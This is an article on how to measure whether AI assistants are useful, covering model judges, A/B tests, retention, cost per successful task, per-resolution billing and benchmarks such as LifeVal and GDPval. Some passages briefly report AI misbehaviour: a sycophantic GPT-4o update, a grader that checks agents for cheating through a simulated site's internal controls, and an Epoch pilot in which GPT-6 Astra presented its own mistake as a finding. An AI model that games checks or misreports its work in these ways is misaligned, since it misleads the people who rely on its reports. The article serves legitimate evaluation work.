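Hong and colleagues tested how well judges predict real users' reactions. They drew the 7,400 cases in *UXBench* from more than 70,000 interactions and ran 26 models on three tasks. In the first, the model must tell whether the user's feedback was positive or negative in each of 2,000 cases, which are split evenly between the two.

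Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 75.3% correct. It recognised 89.1% of the good interactions but only 61.5% of the bad ones, and all 26 models were better at recognising good interactions than bad ones. DeepSeek V3 recognised 99.7% of the good and 11.6% of the bad. The researchers suspect that models tend to look for factual errors, while many of these users disliked answers that were long-winded or insensitive. They trained their own judge on about 17,000 rated interactions. It recognised 72.4% of the bad interactions and was correct on 77.2% overall.

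A lenient judge hides changes as well as inflating the score. If s is the true share of satisfied users, g the share of good interactions the judge recognises and b the share of bad ones, then

share labelled satisfied = s·g + (1 − s)·(1 − b)

Suppose a bad update cuts the true share from 80% to 60%.

| Judge | Labelled satisfied before | Labelled satisfied after | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
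| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79% | 69% | 10 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 95% | 2 points |
| Hong and colleagues' trained judge | 71% | 60% | 11 points |

A company that knows g and b can solve the equation for s to correct the distortion. It has to measure g and b on its own conversations because Hong and colleagues picked difficult cases.

In the other two tasks, models write answers and the trained judge grades them. One task has 4,900 questions whose original answers had drawn negative feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 57.1% of its new answers judged satisfactory. The other has 500 cases in which the user had just complained, and the best result was 12.8%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Models mostly apologised or agreed with the complaint, and only 3.6% of replies went straight to a correction. In a separate sample of 2,000 complaints, over 83% of users left immediately after a poor reply, so silence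 after the reply to a complaint is less ambiguous than silence after an ordinary answer.

Newer models tended to score higher on the second task, but the correlation between release date and score was moderate (0.52 across 16 models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.85). These scores also depend on the judge. In 83.3% of comparisons, five human experts preferred the answer the judge had labelled good, but the sample had only 30 pairs. The judge also learned from people who clicked like or dislike, so it may have picked up the response bias of that small group.

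Using an ordinary model as the grader brings a different problem, which is that it may favor models from its own family. When GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose between pairs of answers, they gave models from their own families 75% to 84% of the wins. OpenAI's use of GPT-5 to assess ChatGPT is less exposed to this, because GPT-5 looked for the user's reaction and did not grade the answer.

### Online experiments and their sample size

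An A/B test can show whether a new model caused a change in what users do, because it splits them at random between the old and new versions over the same few weeks. Comparing logs from before and after a release doesn't isolate the model's effect, since users and their questions also change from month to month. A common outcome to measure is retention, the share of users who come back within a set period. Retention avoids the response bias of thumbs ratings because it is measured for every user, not just those who choose to give a rating. The company should assign users to a version, rather than single conversations, because if someone had seen both versions, their return couldn't be attributed to either one.

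Small changes in retention need very large groups. The usual rule for the number of users in each group, or arm, is

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the current rate and δ the smallest change worth detecting. The difference between two arms has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors, and 2 × 2.8² is roughly 16. With 40% retention and a half-point change,

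n = 16 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.005² = 153,600

or about 154,000 users per arm. A two-point change needs only 9,600. Few small companies could detect the half-point change, yet it would matter to OpenAI, since half a point of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in mid-2025 is 3.5 million.

Errors by a model judge increase the number of users a test needs. Detecting a rise in satisfied users from 80% to 82% would take about 6,400 users per arm, with one conversation each, if the labels were perfect. With Claude Opus 4.7's error rates, the measured rise shrinks to one point and the test needs about 26,000 users per arm.

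An A/B test compares two versions of an assistant, so it can't show how much better off people are than they would be with no assistant. It can also favour the worse version if the outcome it measures is a poor proxy for usefulness, as happened in OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### When engagement parts from benefit

Engagement is how often, how long and how persistently people use a product. Higher engagement can mean that people benefit more, but someone filing taxes also spends longer with an assistant that keeps getting the figures wrong.

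In August 2025, a little over three months after withdrawing that update, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It added that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But OpenAI also said it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is still a measure of engagement. The two aims can conflict, because an assistant that half settles a tax dispute gives the user more reason to return than one that settles it in a single conversation.

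*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports on a four-week trial by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, and measured their loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

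People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. The assigned conditions had less clear effects. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones but tended to reduce dependence. The trial did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, so those who were becoming lonelier may simply have talked to it more. Either way, using daily minutes to measure success would have given higher scores to users who tended to be lonelier.

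### The case for retention

Returning is still better evidence of value than a long session or a friendly reply, because it takes time, rival assistants are easy to try, and the user has had a chance to find out whether the last answer worked. The evidence is strongest when people stop, since a tool that people can use freely but don't probably isn't helping them much. A post on tianpan.co describes a contact-centre tool, at a company it doesn't name, that scored over 90% on its test set while supervisors went on telling staff to type their notes by hand. The company dropped the tool after 18 months.

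ChatGPT's records contain some evidence that people come back for more than novelty. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they signed up. The earliest group's total messages fell somewhat during 2023, began growing again in late 2024, and were higher than ever by mid-2025. The researchers attribute the renewed growth to better models and users slowly discovering new uses. Messages per weekly active user also rose in every group, but that is weaker evidence because the average leaves out people who quit. The earliest group's total does fall when people quit, although a few very heavy users could have produced the growth.

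A return visit is stronger evidence that an assistant was useful if the user has since learned whether its help was any good. Someone who returns to a tax assistant the next spring has usually heard from the tax office about their last filing, so yearly retention is a good measure for that product and weekly retention is the wrong one. Someone who returns every evening for reassurance about a quarrel may not have had a chance to find out whether the advice was good.

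## Counting finished tasks and their cost

People come back to an assistant because they think it helps, but the number of visits doesn't measure how much work it finished. A company that pays for the work can count finished tasks directly. It usually reports a task success rate, which can vary widely for the same work depending on how good the company requires a result to be and which attempts it includes.

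### Defining "done"

OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), by chief financial officer Sarah Friar, advises businesses to pick one workflow, define what "done" means for it, and record the result in the software staff already use for it. A support team might count resolved customer issues, and engineers might count code changes that pass their tests. Friar's overall measure is "useful intelligence per dollar", which a business applies by asking whether AI completes work that matters, what each successful task costs, whether people can depend on the results, and whether each dollar buys more as usage grows.

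Friar's company, OpenAI, sells the product that her scorecard would measure. Her evidence for its models consists of benchmark scores, counts of the text they generate and estimated fees, all of which leave out the staff time she tells buyers to include. But her method doesn't depend on that evidence, and buyers can apply it to any vendor's model.

A firm that prepares tax returns with an assistant could count a return as finished once a preparer has found no error affecting the tax and the IRS has accepted it. Counting every return the assistant produces would include wrong ones. The firm's filing software can record both conditions, but they don't appear in the chat log. The definition also needs a cutoff date, because IRS acceptance usually comes within days and shows only that the return passed basic checks, while a letter about a mistake can take months.

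Friar suggests sorting results into those that were ready to use, those that needed correction (another attempt or human edits) and those that a person had to finish. Suppose the firm starts 200 returns with the assistant and records how long its preparers spend on them.

| Result | Returns | Preparer's time per return | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to use | 120 | 9 minutes of checking | 18 hours |
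| Needs correction | 50 | 30 minutes | 25 hours |
| Needs a person | 30 | 2 hours | 60 hours |

A vendor could report a success rate of 60% (returns ready as delivered), 71% (the same returns, with those a person took over left out of the total) or 85% (corrected returns also counted as successes). All three are calculated correctly, so a buyer has to ask which attempts are counted. The time column shows that the 30 returns that needed a person took up more than half of the preparers' hours. "Needs correction" can cover anything from one wrong digit to a return that would have been quicker to do from scratch.

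### Cost per successful task

Friar's formula adds up the full cost of the work, including staff time, retries and rework, and divides it by the number of tasks that met the quality bar. If each attempt costs f in model fees and r in human review, and succeeds with probability p, then

cost per successful task = (f + r) / p

Suppose model A costs $0.20 an attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while model B costs $1.00 and succeeds 90% of the time. A preparer whose time costs $40 an hour spends nine minutes reviewing each attempt, which adds $6.

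| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees only | $0.20 / 0.6 = $0.33 | $1.00 / 0.9 = $1.11 |
| With $6 of review per attempt | $6.20 / 0.6 = $10.33 | $7.00 / 0.9 = $7.78 |

Model A is cheaper on fees alone, but each failure wastes a review, so B becomes cheaper when review costs more than $1.40 an attempt, or about two minutes of the preparer's time. Friar is right that the cheapest model may not give the cheapest results, but this depends on the cost of review. Where a program can check the output almost for free, as with some code, A is still cheaper.

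The formula assumes that the firm retries a failed task until it succeeds and that each attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, a model that misreads an unusual return will probably misread it again, so the firm would hand the task to a person. If the person's work costs h, the average cost becomes f + r + (1 − p)h. This is less than h, the cost without AI, exactly when (f + r) / p is less than h, so the cost per successful task is also the break-even price. Model B saves money on tasks that would cost more than $7.78 to do by hand, and model A on tasks that would cost more than $10.33. Neither saves money on a ten-minute task that costs $6.67 by hand.

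Errors that reviewers miss can outweigh all these costs. If reviewers overlook one in ten wrong returns, and each one later costs $200 to correct, the missed errors add $8 to each of A's attempts and $2 to each of B's. The cost per successful task then rises to $23.67 for A and $10.00 for B.

Review is already a serious constraint for heavy users. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees respond by building tools to monitor the agents. Monitoring reduces the time spent on review, but a company that relies on it also has to measure how many errors get through. Few firms use AI as intensively as Anthropic, so review probably takes less time elsewhere.

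### Success as judged by a model

The developer of a general assistant usually has only the transcript to show whether a task succeeded. For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) sampled one week of usage from November 2025. They took one million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, and one million records from its API, which businesses use to connect their own software to Claude. To estimate how often tasks succeeded, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge each transcript.

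| Transcripts | Judged successful |
|---|---|
| All Claude.ai conversations | 67% |
| Claude.ai, prompts needing less than a high school education to understand | 70% |
| Claude.ai, prompts needing a college education | 66% |
| Claude.ai, software development | 61% |
| Claude.ai, managing personal life | 78% |
| All API records | 49% |
| API, tasks that would take a person less than an hour | about 60% |
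| API, tasks that would take a person five hours or more | about 45% |

Success fell only slightly as the education level of prompts rose, but on the API it fell considerably as tasks got longer. The trend line for API tasks fell to 50% success at tasks that take a human 3.5 hours. Extending the trend line for Claude.ai put the 50% point at about 19 hours. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, had estimated the 50% point at 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the sample.

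These lengths are hard to compare because METR gives every model the same software tasks, whereas Claude's users choose what to bring. If they avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the measured success rate overstates how often Claude would succeed across all tasks. The rate may also stay flat when a better model arrives, because people give it harder work. Claude.ai users can also break a long job into steps and correct Claude as they go.

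Appel and colleagues suggest that such back-and-forth may explain why success was higher on Claude.ai than on the API. Another possible reason is that each API record holds a single request and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. A judge that reads only step four of a ten-step job may mark the job unfinished even if a later step completed it.

The researchers checked the judge against one human researcher's ratings on a small set of transcripts from users who had sent feedback. For the API, they used internal and artificial data. They claim only that the measure points in the right direction, not that its values are exact. The percentages are more useful for comparing kinds of task than for stating how often Claude succeeds, and even the comparisons may be skewed. When code fails, the user often pastes the error message into the chat, but someone with a bad travel plan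 may just close the window. This could explain some of the gap between software and personal tasks.

The choice of judge also affects the result. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, used three models as judges to grade every model's work on the same 1,000 tasks. The average pass rate was 62.3% with GPT-5.4 as judge, 63.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 65.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Most models kept their rank, but Claude Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth depending on the judge. When models score a few points apart, changing the judge could change which one a buyer picks.

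### What the judge cannot see

A judge that reads only the transcript has no evidence of what happens afterwards, such as whether the user sent the email Claude drafted, or whether the IRS wrote to them about a missing form.

A company can estimate how many errors surface later by drawing a random sample of tasks marked successful, waiting until mistakes would normally have surfaced, and having an expert check the results. If 20 of 200 turn out to be wrong, about 10% of the recorded successes were failures, give or take 4 percentage points. A recorded success rate of 67% would then be closer to 60%. Comparing costs before and after a change of model requires using the same waiting period for both.

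A success may also have made little difference to the user. In the same transcripts, Claude estimated that users could have completed 88% of the tasks by themselves. The figure was 96% for managing personal life and 82% for software development, so people needed Claude less in the category where it succeeded more often. They may still have saved time, which the success rate doesn't measure. The success rate does affect estimates of time saved, and Anthropic cut its forecast of AI's effect on US productivity growth by a third or more once it counted failures. The rate depends on the user as well as the model, since Anthropic (2026) found in the March edition of the index that experienced users succeed more often.

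### The 93% figure

Press coverage of the June 2026 edition gave a much higher number. According to the summary at the top of Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains, Learning Benefits* (2026), 93% of Claude conversations produced "useful outcomes". The news agency story below the summary used the more accurate phrase "tangible outputs".

Anthropic (2026) used a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to label the main output of each conversation in Claude's chat service and in Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks. It called these outputs artifacts and defined them broadly to include documents, code and explanations in the chat window. The classifier found an artifact in 93% of conversations, but this figure does not measure usefulness. Explanations were the most common, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%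 and guidance at 11%.

The 93% includes any artifact Claude produced, even a wrong explanation or a report that nobody reads. Claude nearly always produced something, but that is a much easier standard to meet than the success measure in the January edition. Subtracting that edition's 67% from 93% would not give the share of bad outputs, because the samples came from different months and products.

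The news story also described the 9,700 people who answered Anthropic's survey as 9,700 "interactions" that the company had analysed. The 93% came from the classifier, not from ratings by these users.

Outsiders can't easily check such counts. Anthropic acknowledged in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of labs hold most of the data on real use. It had run a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies, and Anthropic collected the data and gave them aggregate results to analyse independently. But aggregate results aren't enough to check whether the judge labelled a particular conversation correctly.

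### Paying per resolved case

Some customer service vendors charge for each case their assistant resolves, so they pay the model fees for failed attempts. The buyer still bears the cost of unhappy customers and of cases that come back, and the bill depends on how the vendor defines "resolved".

Intercom, a customer-service software company, charges $0.99 for each resolution by its assistant, Fin. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* explains that Intercom charges for both confirmed and assumed resolutions. A resolution is confirmed if the customer replies with something like "that helped", and assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help after Fin's last answer. A customer who finds the answer useless and gives up therefore counts as a resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the case to a person.

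Zendesk changed how it counts resolutions in May 2026. It now waits 72 hours after the customer's last message, and then a language model reads the conversation to judge whether the assistant met the request. Zendesk calls conversations that pass this check "verified" resolutions and deducts only those from the business's paid allowance. If the customer stopped replying but the conversation fails the check, Zendesk calls it "contained" and doesn't deduct it.

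| What happens | Fin | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|
| Customer stops replying after an answer | Charged | Charged only if a language model judges the request resolved |
| Customer asks for a person | Usually not charged | Not charged |
| Assistant hands the case to staff as the company planned | Charged | Not charged |
| Customer comes back | Charge removed if they return to the same conversation | Not charged if they follow up within 72 hours |

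A company can set Intercom's Fin to collect information before it passes a customer to staff. If the customer asks for a person and then stops replying without giving that information, Intercom still counts the conversation as resolved. It doesn't charge, though, when the customer stops replying after Fin asks a clarifying question, because Fin hasn't given an answer.

Intercom introduced the charge for planned handoffs along with a broader billing unit, the "outcome". It argues that this lets companies include a person where compliance rules require one. Paying for a handoff is reasonable, since Fin may have done most of the work by then, but the case isn't finished. A buyer who counts every paid outcome as a resolution would repeat the IRS's mistake of counting taxpayers it had referred elsewhere. Marketing can also make the terms less clear. According to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution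 of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, customers pay only when the user confirms that the answer worked, but Intercom's current terms also charge when the user doesn't reply.

Zendesk adopted its stricter rules after complaints about an earlier version. Under its 2024 pricing, Zendesk could count a resolution if its bot shared help articles in a generated reply and an AI check found the reply relevant, even if the customer clicked on none of the articles. On Zendesk's forum page *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (2024), one customer with a monthly allowance of 210 resolutions reported about 1,300 in 30 days, many of them false, and expected to pay more than $10,000 extra a year. These figures come from one buyer, but they show how much the definition of a resolution can affect what a customer pays.

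SparrowDesk, a smaller vendor, counts an issue as resolved after 24 hours of silence from the customer, while Zendesk waits 72 hours. If a customer tries the suggested fix over the weekend and writes back on Monday, SparrowDesk could count the issue as resolved when Zendesk would not.

### Testing the vendor's count

A buyer can test any of these counts by looking for customers who came back about the same problem within, say, 30 days, whether by chat, email or phone. The test has to track customers rather than conversations, because Intercom removes the charge only when the customer returns to the same conversation. If the customer phoned instead, the buyer would still be charged.

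Counting repeat contacts misses customers who gave up or took their business elsewhere. To find them, the buyer needs an audit by someone with no stake in the count. The auditor should check the transcript and the customer's account for a random sample of resolved cases, since only the account shows whether a promised refund went out. Zendesk's model check relies on the text of the conversation, and it is less independent because the seller runs it.

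Suppose a vendor handles 1,000 conversations and bills 600 as resolved, at $0.99 each.

| Step | Resolved cases | Cost per resolved case |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's count | 600 | $0.99 |
| After removing 90 customers who came back by any channel | 510 | $1.16 |
| After an audit finds 20 failures in a sample of 100 of those | about 408 | about $1.46 |

The share of conversations resolved falls from 60% to 41%. With only 100 audited cases, the true cost could plausibly be anywhere from $1.32 to $1.62, so a larger sample would help in a close decision. Even $1.62 may be far less than a case costs when staff handle it. A fair comparison applies the same tests to staff, since some of their customers also come back and some cases they close would also fail an audit.

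## Building tests from the tasks people value

Counting finished tasks requires an assistant that people already use, so a company choosing an assistant or deciding whether to release one needs a test it can run beforehand. Ordinary benchmarks predict usefulness poorly, partly because their designers choose tasks that are easy to score. A better test would draw its tasks from the things people most want help with and give the model the information a real user would have. Someone who knows the right result would write the rubric, and real users would do the tasks with the assistant.

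In November 2026 OpenAI released a benchmark that closely follows the first three of these steps. *LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on personal tasks such as managing money, moving home and finding childcare.

### Weighting tasks by value

Yang and colleagues took their list of activities from time-use surveys, which record how people spend a whole day. They considered weighting each activity by the time people spend on it, but rejected this for two reasons. Some tasks are short or rare but have serious consequences, such as preparing a tax return or choosing health insurance. Others, such as sleeping and eating, take many hours that an assistant can't save. For paid work, hours multiplied by wages give a rough value, but most personal tasks have no comparable wage.

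The researchers therefore surveyed Americans about their willingness to pay, a measure economists also use to value whole products. Respondents imagined a digital assistant that gave expert advice and carried out digital tasks without mistakes, but did no physical work. For each of up to 30 activities, they stated the most they would have paid for its help throughout 2025.

| Group of activities | Estimated value to US consumers per year |
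|---|---|
| Household activities and services, including managing finances | $505 billion |
| Caring for and helping others | $329 billion |
| Personal care, including health services and banking | $239 billion |
| Education | $190 billion |
| Government services and civic obligations, including taxes | $46 billion |
| Eating and drinking | $3 billion |

Someone who eats for an hour a day and spends 12 hours a year on a tax return spends 30 times as long eating. Yet the group of tasks that includes taxes came out about 15 times as valuable as eating and drinking.

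Before averaging the answers for an activity, the researchers lowered any above the 95th percentile to that percentile. If 60 of 100 people answer $0, 36 answer $50 and 4 answer $5,000, the plain average is $218 and the capped average is $20. The cap stops a few careless answers from determining the ranking, but it also understates the value if those four people meant it. The number of tasks planned for each activity was then

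tasks = 800 × (value of the activity / total value), rounded down

Activities worth less than about $2 billion a year got no tasks. The 148 that got at least one were worth about $1.7 trillion a year in total.

That total is a poor estimate of what assistants are worth. It comes to more than $6,300 a year per respondent, and the researchers never asked people whether they would pay that much for all the help together. It is also an estimate for a perfect assistant. The weights are more trustworthy, because exaggeration that inflates every activity by the same proportion cancels out when the researchers divide by the total.

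The weights still depend on a fairly small group. Of the 3,837 people who completed the survey, the researchers kept only the 1,826 who passed all five comprehension and attention checks. At 30 activities each, that gives at most about 370 answers per activity. The ranking was only moderately related to consumer spending, wages and people's feelings during each activity (R² of about 0.4, where 1 is a perfect fit). Yang and colleagues think willingness to pay captures something these measures miss, such as the long-run importance of managing money. Noise in the survey would also weaken the relationship.

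### Context and grading

People could write a task for LifeVal only if they had done that task several times in their own lives and followed the results for over a year. Someone who has lived with a choice of health insurance knows whether it was a good one, while a professional task writer would have to guess.

Each task combined a request with its writer's own ChatGPT conversations and memories (facts that ChatGPT keeps about a user), with personal details removed or replaced. It could also include files, such as medical test results, and other facts the model needed. The model worked in a simulated computer environment, where it might find an email in an inbox or fill in a form. Yang and colleagues give the example of "What should I have for dinner?", which has no correct answer in general, but answers can be graded once the model has information about the person's tastes and recent meals.

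LifeVal's task writers also wrote its rubrics, and each task passed at least three rounds of human review. One reviewer checked that the task was difficult enough, so LifeVal scores may understate how well models handle ordinary errands.

Two automated graders, both using GPT-5.6, then scored the work. The first marked each rubric item separately, using the model's answer, any files it had made and a record of changes to the simulated environment, so it could check that the model had sent an email, which a judge reading only a transcript can't do. The second looked for cheating, such as accessing a simulated website's internal controls, and gave a score of zero if it found any.

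Seventeen people also graded GPT-5.5's work on 30 of the tasks. Their average grade was 83.6%, against 84.2% from GPT-5.6, and the two sets of grades had a correlation of 0.86. The agreement is good, but it covers only one model's work. Model graders can favour models from their own family, and LifeVal's results include only OpenAI models, so the check doesn't show that GPT-5.6 would grade a competitor's model fairly.

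### What LifeVal found

Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on 169 tasks. Scores rose overall after GPT-5.2, and the researchers attribute the rise to better training in using computers, browsers and connections to other software. GPT-5.2 was the only model that sometimes ran out of tokens, the units of text a model processes, before giving a final answer.

The most persistent failure was giving incorrect information or a bad recommendation, often because the model had missed something in the user's past conversations. In tests of which information the models used, removing the extra facts supplied with a task lowered scores substantially, while removing past conversations and memories had a much smaller effect. Hiding the extra facts inside old conversations lowered scores about as much as deleting them.

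| Where the needed information was | Share of rubric items met |
|---|---|
| Extra facts supplied with the task | 55.8% |
| The same facts, hidden in past conversations | 41.5% |
| ChatGPT's memories | 47.8% |
| Past conversations | 33.3% |

Even the 33.3% may be too high. The researchers inspected items that the model always met and that should have required past conversations. In every case, the information was also available elsewhere or could be guessed from conversation titles. A filer who told the assistant about a second job last spring is therefore safer mentioning it again.

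GPT-6 Astra more often left a required action undone or reported that it couldn't find or verify something. OpenAI links this to the model being its most aligned so far. The rubric counts both behaviors as failures, but a user would usually rather hear that the assistant couldn't find a form than receive an invented figure.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that time-use surveys may miss newer activities and that their own survey was in English and centred on the US. Respondents also had to imagine an assistant that doesn't exist, so their answers may not match what they would actually pay. Some scores can change between runs because the stored copy of the web isn't frozen. The value formula gave a target of 702 tasks, but the test has only 169 for 148 kinds of activity, which is too few to show much about any one of them.

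### Sampling tasks by occupation

OpenAI's earlier benchmark, *GDPval*, released in 2025, covers paid work. It includes 44 occupations in which people do much of their work digitally, chosen from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Other experts compare the model's work with a human's, choose the one they prefer or call a tie, and explain why in writing.

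GDP determines which occupations are included, but each one gets the same number of tasks, so the overall score, unlike LifeVal's, is not weighted by economic value. GPT-5.2 Pro led in February 2026, winning 60% of comparisons and tying 14%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review published by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Brand and Burnham suspected that Claude Opus 4.6 would score higher, and newer models have since appeared.

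A 74% rate of wins and ties doesn't mean that AI can do 74% of the work in these jobs. Brand and Burnham point out that each task comes with all the information needed and no chance to ask questions, whereas office workers have to find out what is wanted. Little is known about how the experts judged, so some may have rewarded polish over substance. About 5% of tasks ask for forecasts of a period that has since passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

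Two similar tests gave lower scores in the same month. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law that take people about two hours, with irrelevant files mixed in. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, 30%. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects that took people 29 hours on average, mostly in design, video and other visual work. Evaluators judged Opus 4.6's work at least as good as the paid freelancer's on 4% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, against 2.5% for the best system when the index began. Some of that rise may come from better software around the models.

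Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that selecting fields by their share of GDP is a mistake because AI's effects are so uneven. Their own test, built for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but it makes the test a poor guide for a tax office choosing an assistant or a family buying a house.

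### Epoch's test on its own work

An organisation can avoid arguing over which occupations to include by testing models on its own tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposed picking tasks that people do regularly and repeatedly testing AI on them. Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried this with tasks from his own job, and the AI failed all of them.

Epoch has since extended the idea to a collection of its staff's tasks, including graphic design and planning research. It grades AI output by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised the result of every task if a person had submitted it.

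Most items in a rubric can be easy while the harder ones matter most. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A manager who missed the mistake would have drawn a false conclusion from an otherwise competent report. Small error rates on individual items also compound. If a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each of ten items, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% per item, it does so about 60% of the time.

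In November, Kelly Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard, although Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch's index of general capability.

Epoch's staff may still save time by correcting a model's draft, which a pass mark for full automation doesn't measure. Epoch also removed a basic charting task from the collection because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that AI has mastered, the test's average score will understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

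### Reliability

A good average score can also hide inconsistency, such as an assistant getting the same simple task right one day and wrong the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested for this at Google with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

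Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each try, and that its tries are independent. Then

right at least once in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

right on all k tries = p^k

If an assistant has a 97% chance of completing a task on each of four independent tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is almost 100%, while its chance of succeeding every time is 89%. Many benchmarks report single tries or the best of several, and reporting the best of several hides this inconsistency.

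The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. When they had to answer every related version of a question correctly on every try, they averaged 85.8%. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. These five models solved every family of related questions at least once, so their mistakes depended on the attempt or the version of the question.

Users can work around a predictable weakness. Someone filing taxes who knows that an assistant always gets foreign income wrong can take that part to an accountant. If the assistant instead makes mistakes on a random 3% of steps, a figure that depends on 30 steps would be right only about 40% of the time. The filer then has to check every step, which uses up the time saved.

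Cheaper models can be much less consistent. Across the 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A company could therefore see a small model succeed in a demonstration and then find that customers can't rely on it.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because a failure on them would be surprising, not because users ask them often, so the 85.8% doesn't estimate how often assistants handle everyday requests consistently. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who only exchanges text with an assistant would probably see fewer mistakes.

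### People at the keyboard

All these tests give the model a prepared request. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) had members of the public make the request themselves. They gave medical scenarios written for the study to 1,298 people in the UK, who had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

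The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they liked, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

When tested alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure, so the models had no detectable usefulness for diagnosis despite their own high accuracy.

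Some of the failure came from the conversations, because people left out details the model needed and didn't always include the right condition in their final answer when the model mentioned it. The researchers also tried simulated patients, which were language models playing the user, but they did not predict how real people failed. This is a serious problem for Mondal and Bhardwaj's proposal to make testing cheaper with simulated users, although they would first calibrate theirs against real conversations.

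The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also reading about invented symptoms, so the trial can't show what happens to patients in clinics. The control group was essential because without it, the researchers would have known that people using the models did worse than the models alone, but not whether the models had helped them.

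In a newer experiment, Naveed and Fain tested people and models working together on email drafts. The results suggest that a large gap in benchmark scores may not matter for a particular task. But no group wrote with other kinds of help, so the experiment can't show how much better the assistant was than the alternatives.

Adding such groups to a pre-release test is affordable. By the sample-size rule for online experiments, detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people who finish a task correctly takes about 400 people with the assistant and 400 without it. Detecting a rise of 5 points takes about 1,600 in each group.

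LifeVal's tasks would be hard to use this way, because the right answer depends on the facts of one person's life, which that person already knows. Researchers could write invented cases, as Bean and colleagues did, and give everyone the same facts. They could instead recruit people who are about to do the task for themselves, such as people with a tax return due, and check the results months later. The second design is slower, but participants would bring their own documents and have a reason to get the answer right.

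## Running a randomised trial of time saved

Randomising the use of an assistant can also show how much time it saves. When people choose for themselves, they use AI on the work they expect it to speed up. If a tax preparer uses an assistant for simple returns and does the complicated ones by hand, the AI-assisted returns will take less time even if the assistant didn't help. Tossing a coin for each return removes this selection effect, so any difference in average time comes from the assistant or from chance.

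### Assigning tasks, people or teams

The cheapest design tosses the coin for each task, so that everyone works sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Differences in skill between people then largely cancel out. A trial that assigns people to work always or never with AI needs many more of them. Suppose N people do m tasks each, half of the work uses AI, and AI has the same effect on everyone. Let σ be the spread (standard deviation) of one person's task times and τ the spread between people's typical times, both on a logarithmic scale, where 0.1 is about 10%. The squared standard error of the estimated effect is then

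assigning tasks: 4σ² / (N·m)

assigning people: 4(τ² + σ²/m) / N

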